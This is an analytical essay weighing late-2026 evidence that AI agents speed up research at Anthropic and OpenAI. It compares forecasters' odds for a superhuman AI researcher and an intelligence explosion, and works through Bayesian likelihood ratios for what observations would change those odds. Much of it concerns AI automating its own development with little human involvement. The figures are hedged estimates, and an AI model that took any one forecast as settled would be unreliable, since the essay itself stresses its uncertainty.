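OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, contains much more public data than METR's report. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

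The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents reached $2,400 in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These figures measure inputs to research, and a company could double its use of agents but gain little if people had to discard most of the results. OpenAI's researchers did complain of low-quality output that needed close review. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* likewise notes that OpenAI's counts of research activity do not by themselves establish faster scientific progress.

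The closest match to METR's headline number is OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024, so on that comparison progress at OpenAI is only about 17% faster.

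A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation fits this modest figure surprisingly well. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, respondents gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. Someone who gives that answer thinks 60% of the team with agents would do about as much as the whole team without them, which implies that agents multiply productivity by about 1.7. In Cotra's simple model, that would speed up overall progress by about 15%. The agreement is partly luck, since a hypothetical trade is a crude measure and teams rarely lose output in proportion to the people who leave. But respondents had to weigh agents against something valuable, so their answers are probably a better guide than the Slack polls that produced a figure of 12.

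Part of the gap between 1.9 at Anthropic and 1.17 at OpenAI comes from the baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the OpenAI comparison uses Epoch's estimate of the frontier, which includes the best models from any company. If Anthropic used to gain only 9 points a year because it lagged behind, a 1.9-fold increase would bring it to about 17, almost the same as OpenAI now. If it used to gain 14, the same increase would bring it to nearly 27, far above OpenAI's rate. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, and METR offers catching up as one possible explanation. Another is that Anthropic may have tuned its models less to the tests.

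Some of the gap is probably real. Anthropic may use its models more effectively, or the newest models may help more than those OpenAI had for most of the period. But OpenAI's result makes it risky to apply METR's finding to the whole industry, and a forecast for AI in general should probably use a speed-up of less than twofold.

Whether the loop can run without people also depends on who comes up with the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked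 on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

### Naam's case that real work lags behind the tests

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside a company. In September, he interpreted OpenAI's first data on real research tasks, which covered January to July, as showing almost no improvement. He later estimated that agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and tasks of about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

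Naam is persuasive about the level, because real tasks come with vague goals and unfamiliar code, and an agent that fails one short task in five needs someone to check everything it does. He also argues that the gap is widening, since the 80% figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from extrapolating METR's benchmark.

Growth looks different in OpenAI's figures for longer tasks. In both March and October, success fell by about ten percentage points when task length doubled. Success rose by 22 or 23 points between those months, which is therefore equivalent to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, slightly faster than METR's benchmark has improved since 2023. Agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing many short ones for ordinary reasons such as ambiguous requests. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed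 which tasks they give to agents, which could exaggerate or understate the trend.

Naam and METR therefore disagree less than they appear to. Naam's figures measure work that AI completes reliably on its own, whereas METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance. An assistant that often fails can still be very useful to someone who quickly spots the failures. Naam's evidence counts much more against predictions that AI will soon run research by itself than against METR's finding. An intelligence explosion would eventually require AI to run research almost entirely by itself.

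### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A company can get a twofold speed-up from a feedback loop that later fades. Suppose that within a year AI goes from contributing almost nothing to multiplying researchers' effort tenfold. Progress jumps because so much labour arrives at once. If AI's contribution then stopped growing, ideas would continue to get harder to find and progress would slow towards its old pace. Cotra points out that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate, since the human workforce grows no faster than before. The loop sustains itself only if the returns to research, r, stay above 1.

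The first jump would happen whether r were 0.7 or 1.3, so seeing it is little evidence for either value. It is evidence against the view that waiting to run experiments would prevent AI from speeding up research at all. But if Anthropic's researchers really work about ten times as fast, most of that gain does not reach the models, and a likely reason is a shortage of computing power for experiments.

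The speed-up at Anthropic also happened while the company's hardware kept growing. METR found only that training compute had not grown *faster* than before. If compute had accounted for half of earlier progress and had then stopped growing, a twofold speed-up would have been at most 1.5-fold, and probably less, because researchers would also have had no additional computing power for experiments. A software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed, would have to overcome that loss.

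In July, METR announced a paper that models whether feedback from AI could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Tom Cunningham of METR and his colleagues judged in September that the feedback was not yet that strong. METR's November report doesn't contradict them, because feedback too weak to sustain acceleration can still double the pace of research for a while. OpenAI had cautioned in its first research report, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), that tasks that are hard to automate could become a bottleneck as they fill more of each researcher's day.

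METR sees a significant risk that the acceleration will increase. It found no clear bottleneck and thought its estimate might be too low, partly because some growth rates had recently risen again. Several forecasters came to expect superintelligence sooner because of the report. But a rate that kept rising without a matching increase in hardware and staff would be much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than a single doubling.

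## The odds individual forecasters give, and why they differ

METR's report on Anthropic led some forecasters to move their dates years earlier, while others barely changed theirs. The table lists the odds that named people have given for an intelligence explosion or a milestone leading up to it, along with some prominent people who give no number.

| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
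|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | End of 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Before 2028 | 35–65% | The same |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year | About 1 in 3 | Development does not slow |
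| Zvi Mowshowitz, newsletter writer | November 2026 | SAR | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Relayed by Dwarkesh Patel | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | Above 50% | – |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize | Relayed by Dwarkesh Patel | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% | – |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | End of 2028 | About 60% | – |
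| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | February 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | Within ten years | 90% | – |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | 25% | – |
| Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders | 2023 | Transformative AGI | 2043 | Under 1% | – |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | No number; expects it | – |
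| Sergiu Klainerman, mathematician | October 2026 | AI that supplies the new ideas AI research needs | Foreseeable future | No number; sceptical | – |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | By January 2026 | The *AI 2027* scenario | 2027 | No number; calls it fiction | – |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | September 2026 | Human-level intelligence from language models | None | No number; sceptical | – |

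Few of these people are forecasting the same thing. Clark's 60% shows how much the description matters. Shapira (2026), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy & Liron's Bet*, lists it as the chance of "recursive self-improvement", which in the broad sense is already happening. The Decoder's account from May describes the much stricter event in the table, and says Clark gave that event about a 30% chance by 2027.

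All of the deadlines fall well before 2100, which affects high and low odds differently. If Christiano is right about one in three within a year, the chance by 2100 without a slowdown must be at least one in three. Doubts about 2027 don't limit the chance by 2100 in this way. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil expected full automation to take about three more decades, which would leave some 45 years of the century. LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, but someone could agree with him and still expect another method to succeed by 2060. Marcus's remark, relayed in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, was about one dated scenario.

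### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how an intelligence explosion might unfold. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents would begin to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI would pass human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence would follow by early 2028.

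The team then moved its dates back. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, in large part because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.)

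The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than either had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

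METR's November report then contradicted the assumption that had pushed the dates back. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive on the team. He had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Everyone on the team now expects SAR in 2027.

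They reached that date by several methods.

| Method | What it extends into the future | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate at which AI gets better at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
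| Uplift per index point | Growth in the extra speed-up that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The labour method is the easiest to follow by hand. In August, Kokotajlo used a version of it to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. He guessed that AI doubled a software engineer's speed, that the gain over working without AI was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain is the speed-up minus one, so it has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys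 suggested after a correction for one unusually strong model, the date is November 2027. If it is eight months, the date is June 2029. A few months' difference in the doubling time moves the date by a year or more, and the doubling time comes mostly from people's impressions of their own productivity.

For the last row, the team used its full model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for the unknowns, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median arrival date for SAR in those futures was February 2027. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later, because in most of the futures that reached 1.7 by November, the speed-up was growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those six months.

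Filtering in this way assumes that the model is right and that we happen to live in one of its rarer futures, but an observation that was very unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt it. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a model under which the observed speed-up had a 4% chance. She gives the other 10% to a rival explanation under which it had a 30% chance, perhaps that the measurement is too high or that one big training run caused a temporary jump. After the observation, the model has a weight of 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% and the rival has a weight of 0.1 × 30% = 3%. Her confidence in the model should therefore fall to 3.6 / (3.6 + 3), or about 55%. Lifland and colleagues did look for what had gone wrong with their model, but they described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

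The result also depends on the 1.7 figure. Ord read the same index as showing that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, as METR guessed, other causes alone would have made progress 1.08 times as fast. AI's contribution is then a factor of 1.4 ÷ 1.08, or about 1.3, which removes most of the surprise.

In the median future that survives the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. As partial support, the team's Brendan Halstead in August cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's researchers, however, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. AI could still have median research taste, since a median researcher doesn't supply many core ideas either.

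The team published quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It warned that self-reported gains may be too optimistic and that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these errors very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. It also pointed out that three of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, and that including it would bring the dates closer.

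The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extrapolate from about the same twelve months at the same company. A one-off jump in that period would make nearly all of their forecasts too early. On this evidence, SAR in 2027 is a serious possibility, but Mowshowitz's "somewhat under 50%" seems at least as defensible as "likely".

### Extending trends and multiplying steps

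Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took almost the opposite approach in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), listing ten things that would all have to happen before AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Five concerned software, chips, power and robots, and the other five concerned avoiding derailment by events such as regulation or war. The odds they gave for each step ranged from 16% to 95%, and multiplying them gave 0.4%. Assuming that none of the derailing events gets in the way raises the estimate only to about 1%.

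A forecast that multiplies the probabilities of many steps is very sensitive to the probability given to each one. If ten independent steps each have a 60% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. At 90% each it is 35%, and at 95% each it is 60%. A forecaster who slightly underestimates every step will therefore greatly underestimate the chance that they all happen.

Treating the steps as independent can cause an even larger error. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, AI is easy and each of the ten steps has a 95% chance, while in the other it is hard and each has a 25% chance. Each step taken alone has a 60% chance, as before. But the chance of all ten is about 30%, which is half of 0.95^10 plus a negligible amount from the hard world. Multiplying the ten 60% figures would give about one-fiftieth of that.

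The odds to multiply are those of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In the example, those odds start at 60% and rise to 80%, 90% and 94% for the next three steps, because each success makes it more likely that we are in the easy world. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders asked for the odds in this form, so they did not simply assume independence. But people may not adjust enough, because it is hard to imagine a world in which six difficult things have already gone right and to judge the seventh as if they were in that world.

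Dependence between the steps can also lower the overall probability. If very fast progress alarms voters and governments, technical success makes restrictions more likely, and a forecaster who estimates the two separately will set the overall probability too high.

A list can also miss other routes to the same outcome. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten's *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, a reader combined Alexander's 25% for AGI by 2027 with his odds on how quickly AI would then spread through the economy, and got 1 in 16 for AI replacing half of all knowledge-work positions by 2030. The total should be higher, because it could also happen if AGI arrived in 2028 and adoption was faster.

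Forecasters who extend trends have the opposite problem. A trend line combines the effects of everything that has gone right so far, but it doesn't show which of those things can continue.

Such charts call for particular caution after a year in which spending, staff and AI assistance all rose together at the leading companies. Still, extending trends has usually been the better way to predict AI test scores, and SAR depends on far fewer developments than transformative AGI does, since it doesn't require robots, for instance.

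### What people expect to get in the way

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is similar to the kind of mathematics that AI has become good at, because both reward enormous persistence in pursuing the easier gains. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Christiano says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that two things recently shifted his view: AI's performance on mathematics and computer science research, and METR's report.

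Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, draws a different lesson from the same results. He distinguishes proving theorems from inventing the concepts that make them understandable. For example, Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois later explained why, in terms of the symmetries of the solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Klainerman grants that AI can prove theorems, but asks what objective could train it to invent such concepts. For the foreseeable future, he expects major improvements in AI that require new ideas to come from humans.

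This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon invent a successor to today's methods, but a weaker reason to doubt SAR, because much of AI research consists of engineering and experiments rather than new theory. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes an intermediate outcome in which automated research makes AI improve faster, but only within the present approach. That could produce a few years of very rapid progress without an intelligence explosion.

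Economists tend to worry more about cost. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They concluded that this makes an intelligence explosion less likely, though rising difficulty alone doesn't rule one out.

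### How much to trust evidence that outsiders can't see

Lifland's median moved by about three years after METR's report, while Mowshowitz made only minor changes. Mowshowitz had already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace, so he learned little from a report that confirmed it. The AI Futures team had written in April that it did not put much weight on claims by company researchers, so an outside check gave Lifland new information. The difference had little to do with how much they trust METR. Both reactions are reasonable given what each believed beforehand. Updating fully on the companies' claims and then fully again on METR's report would be a mistake, since both draw on the same internal data.

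Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had already revised his forecast once. In the group's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he explained that two models beating his expectations would not have changed his view much, but their successors then beat them again. Even so, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

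Naam gives more weight to what companies publish about real work. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because Anthropic has released much less detail than OpenAI. Readers can therefore check his argument, but he is mostly describing different companies from the one METR studied. If Anthropic is ahead in using AI for research, he and METR could both be right.

### Whether a political slowdown counts

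Christiano's estimate of one in three assumes that development does not slow. A 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents superintelligence within the year would lower it to about 23%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included regulation in their chain, so their figure already allows for a slowdown caused by regulation.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures team itself was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its documents implied that they did, but some members assumed there would be none. The team then chose to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible. Its published dates could therefore have changed partly because the question became clearer, rather than because of new evidence.

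Christiano and the AI Futures team also want their forecasts to change what happens, and both call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If they persuade enough people, SAR won't arrive in 2027, and no one will know whether it would have arrived otherwise.

### Incentives and who gives a number

Clark and Amodei work for a company that benefits when investors expect AI to become extremely capable. But they also see evidence that outsiders don't, and Amodei has called for frontier development to slow, which would not obviously attract investment. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports his 90% estimate for the next ten years. Anthropic had earlier predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt argued that this was unlikely, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction that could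 be proved wrong.

Independent forecasters also have ties to AI companies and to each other. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and one member of the *AI 2027* team belongs to a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, but AI companies give it free computing credits. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that the AI Futures Project works one floor above METR in Berkeley. People who share a building and many friends are likely to share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

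The sceptics have stakes too. Klainerman is defending the future of his profession, and LeCun is building a company around an alternative to language models. Erdil's interest is less clear, since he co-founded a company to automate all work yet expected that to take decades. Naam describes the forecasters he criticises as competent and honest, and says they built their models before much real-world data existed. Having a stake does not show that someone's argument is wrong, and these stakes could bias estimates either way, so correcting for them would not obviously raise or lower the odds.

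Selection bias probably distorts the picture more. People who find the idea of an intelligence explosion confused or silly rarely put a probability on it, so the numbers in the table come mostly from people who take it seriously. Averaging them would overstate how likely informed people think an intelligence explosion is. The bias gets worse in the weeks after a striking report, when new forecasts come mostly from people who have changed their minds.

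More than a small circle of people now take the possibility seriously, though. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the economist Anton Korinek and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Davidson and Eth, who had called a software explosion "at least decently likely" under certain conditions, are also among the 22. The list is good evidence that people at rival companies and in several academic fields think the question deserves attention. It is much weaker evidence about the odds, because someone who puts an explosion at 5% still has enough reason to ask what would happen if it came.

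## What evidence would move the estimate

Evidence should change a probability estimate only if it was more likely under one hypothesis than under its rival. Once AI does most AI research, the feedback loop might sustain itself until AI is far above human ability, or it might fade before then. Very fast progress would favor the self-sustaining loop only if a loop that later fades would have been less likely to produce it.

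### Updating by likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. The rule for using it is:

**odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio**

Suppose someone gives the loop even odds of sustaining itself. She then reads that a company's rate of progress kept rising for two years after AI took over most of its research. She thinks this had a 40% chance of happening if the loop sustains itself and a 10% chance if it fades. The evidence is four times as likely if the loop sustains itself, so her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, a credence of 80%. Counting gives the same answer. In 100 equally likely futures, the loop sustains itself in 50, and the report appears in 20 of those. The loop fades in the other 50, and the report appears in 5 of those. The loop therefore sustains itself in 20 of the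 25 futures where the report appears.

If progress had not kept rising, her credence would have fallen to 40% (30 futures out of 75). Before she knows the result, her two possible credences, weighted by how likely each is, average to the 50% she started with.

The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises a credence of 1% to about 4%, 5% to about 17%, and 90% to about 97%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still hold very different estimates.

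Doubt about the evidence brings the two probabilities closer together. Suppose she thinks the report has a 30% chance of being unreliable, and that an unreliable report would show rising progress 30% of the time on either hypothesis. The 40% becomes 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 30% = 37%, and the 10% becomes 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%.

| Chance that the report is unreliable | Probability of the report if the loop sustains itself | Probability if it fades | Ratio | Even odds become |
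|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| 30% | 37% | 16% | 2.3 | 70% |
| 60% | 34% | 22% | 1.5 | 61% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 1 | 50% |

Most of the damage comes from the smaller probability, because even a few false alarms outnumber the rare cases in which a fading loop really produces such a result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. So even people who saw it probably shouldn't use a ratio from the top of the table.

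Surveys of company staff are among the weakest evidence. In May, METR objected to a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. If staff would report large gains 90% of the time when gains are large and 80% of the time when they are small, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and a report of large gains would raise the probability that they are real from 50% to 53%.

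Likelihood ratios multiply only when the evidence is independent. A second report with a ratio of 4 would raise an estimate of 80% to 94% if it came from a different company with its own data, but it should change almost nothing if it repeated the first report's internal figures.

### What a 4% surprise should change

Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's report. Under their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of this was less than 4%. The result discredits the forecast's settings, such as how much AI helps researchers at a given level of ability. It doesn't show by itself that an explosion has become much more likely, because the 4% is the probability of the observation under only one model. Calculating the likelihood ratio requires the probability of the observation under each of the two hypotheses about the loop.

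Suppose someone gives even odds that the loop will sustain itself and a 10% chance that AI already helps researchers a great deal in 2026. She thinks a 1.7-fold speed-up has a 40% chance if AI helps that much and a 2% chance if it doesn't, or about 6% overall. If she then sees that speed-up, her probability that AI helps that much should rise from 10% to 69%. But if she thinks such early help is equally likely whether the loop later sustains itself or fades, her odds on the loop should not change.

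She might instead think early help is twice as likely if the loop will sustain itself, say 15% rather than 7.5%. The speed-up then had a 7.7% chance if the loop will sustain itself and a 4.9% chance if it won't. That ratio of 1.6 raises her probability of a self-sustaining loop from 50% to 61%. There is some reason to expect such a link, because both early help and a self-sustaining loop are more probable if AI researchers rarely have to wait for experiments. The link is probably weak, though, because a sudden supply of AI labour speeds up research for a while even when returns are too low to keep the loop going.

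Other explanations of the speed-up also matter. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, estimated that the length of task AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR found no sign of a slowdown at Anthropic by October 2026, which is mild evidence against the prediction, though the slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

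Another explanation is that progress made a one-off jump at Mythos, as Ord suspects. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that such a jump, with no other change of pace, could fit Anthropic's public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. There are only three unreleased models, so this evidence is limited.

The report therefore seems to warrant a likelihood ratio between 1 and 2 on whether the loop will sustain itself, which would raise a 50% estimate to at most 67%. It is much stronger evidence about the next few years, because a high starting speed brings every later milestone closer.

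### When, and whether this century

Most short-run evidence changes the expected date of an explosion more than the chance that one happens by 2100. A simple curve shows the difference:

**chance by the end of year t = C × (1 − 2^(−(t − 2026)/h))**

C is the chance that an explosion ever happens, and h is the number of years the curve takes to reach half of C. The values below are illustrative.

| By the end of | C = 50%, h = 5 years | C = 50%, h = 15 years | C = 20%, h = 5 years |
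|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 21% | 8% | 9% |
| 2040 | 43% | 24% | 17% |
| 2060 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2100 | 50% | 48% | 20% |

If a striking report persuades a forecaster with a C of 50% to cut h from 15 to 5, her estimate for 2030 more than doubles, but her estimate for 2100 rises by less than two percentage points. Forecasters who agree about the near future can also disagree widely about the century. Those in the last two columns give almost the same odds for 2030, but one thinks an explosion by 2100 is more than twice as likely as the other does.

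Evidence about timing changes the estimate more for people who expect slow progress. If C is 50% and h is 60 years, the chance of a singularity by 2100 is 29%. Cutting h to 30 years raises it to 41%.

Years without an intelligence explosion are also evidence. Cotra wrote in November that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If that year passes without superintelligence, rapid compounding becomes much less credible, but a slower explosion only slightly less so. On the curves above, with a C of 50%, reaching the end of 2030 without an explosion would lower the estimate for 2100 from 50% to 36% if h is 5, but only from 48% to 44% if h is 15.

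C depends on conditions that last for decades, such as how steeply the returns to research fall, whether AI can improve far beyond human level before it meets a limit, and whether governments choose to prevent an explosion and keep to that choice. A year of benchmark scores provides little evidence about any of them.

### Which measurement would tell us most

Tadepalli ranked the uncertainties in his model of a software explosion by how much it would matter to learn each one's true value. He measured uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is the share of simulated cases with an explosion. This measure is greatest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

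| What someone learns | Share of the uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| How research work divides between short and long tasks | 2% |
| How easily work on one task replaces work on another | 2% |
| Software's share of the growth in time horizons | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | 0% |
| Everything except efficiency, together | 24% |

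Someone who learned how fast efficiency grows would still, on average, be about as uncertain as a person who gives an explosion a 16% or 84% chance. The remaining 31% of the uncertainty depends on how efficiency combines with the other inputs, so removing it requires knowing both the growth rate and those inputs.

Time horizons get 0% even though forecasters watch that trend closely. In Tadepalli's model, the range of plausible growth rates for time horizons is narrow, and AI usually takes over new tasks fast enough for an explosion at any rate in that range. A trend can therefore be very useful for predicting when AI will do most research without helping much at all to judge whether the loop then sustains itself.

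An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, an average of about 53% of those in the middle three-fifths, and 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Evidence that efficiency growth falls in the middle range would therefore change the estimate little. The fastest fifth contains about 35% of all the draws with an explosion and 6% of those without one, so evidence that growth falls there would have a likelihood ratio of about 6 in favor of an explosion.

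That ratio assumes the model is right. Suppose someone gives the model only a 50% chance of being a good guide, and thinks that if it isn't, efficiency growth is unrelated to explosions. The probability of a result in the fastest fifth is then about 27% if there will be an explosion and 13% if there won't, so the ratio falls to about 2. By the same method, a result in the slowest fifth has a ratio of about one-third, which lowers a 50% probability of an explosion to 25%.

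Better data would also need to cover efficiency growth and staff growth over the same period. Tadepalli compares efficiency growth between April 2024 and November 2025 with staff growth measured mostly since late 2022. A company could supply matching figures from its own records. METR's access at Anthropic included data on improvements in the efficiency of running models, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so some outsiders may already have seen figures close to the ones that matter most, though they can't publish what Anthropic redacted.

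### Observations that could settle more of it

The table gives a rough factor by which each observation should multiply the odds that an intelligence explosion happens by 2100. The efficiency factors come from the calculation above, and the others are judgments.

| Observation | Direction and rough strength | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the newest models grows very fast | Up, about 2 times | AI companies, evaluators with inside access; outsiders only from the prices of open models |
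| Efficiency of the newest models grows very slowly | Down, about 3 times | The same |
| Progress keeps accelerating for two years while computing power stays flat | Up, 5 times or more | A company whose hardware stops growing |
| AI originates and completes important research without people | Up, less than 2 times; brings dates forward by years | AI companies, evaluators with inside access |
| New ideas have to pass experiments at the largest scale | Down, about 2 times | AI companies; academics only with small models |
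| Progress slows for years after AI does all the research | Down, 5 times or more | AI companies first, then anyone who tests released models |
| Governments enforce a pause | Down, slightly for a short pause and greatly for one that lasts most of the century | Everyone |

Faster AI progress with flat computing power would be very informative because it nearly matches the definition of a software explosion. Companies are unlikely to hold computing power flat on purpose while they compete to buy chips, but a shortage could force them to. A cheaper test would give several research teams the same hardware and different amounts of AI labour. If ten times the labour produced only slightly more progress, experiments would probably be the bottleneck.

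Autonomous research is easier to watch for, and one forecast gives dates for it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on its own automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If this happens, forecasts that put automated research in the 2030s will have been badly wrong. Such automation would add much less to the chance of an explosion this century, because many people who expect the loop to fade also expect AI to do most of the research before the loop fades.

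It may also be hard to recognise when a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could not be more definite, even with extensive private data.

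Companies could learn about the experiment bottleneck from records they already keep, by checking how often ideas that work on a small model also work on the largest one. If they rarely do, the bottleneck is severe. That finding should only halve the odds of a singularity this century, since companies have decades to build more hardware and AI might help them.

The strongest evidence against a singularity would be a stall in progress after AI research is fully automated. Suppose AI does all the research at several companies, hardware keeps growing, and progress still slows for five years. If that outcome has a 60% chance when the feedback loop of AI improving AI fades, and a 10% chance when the loop sustains itself, then a 50% estimate that the loop sustains itself would fall to 14%. A stall while people still do a tenth of the work would be much weaker evidence, because that tenth could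 be the bottleneck.

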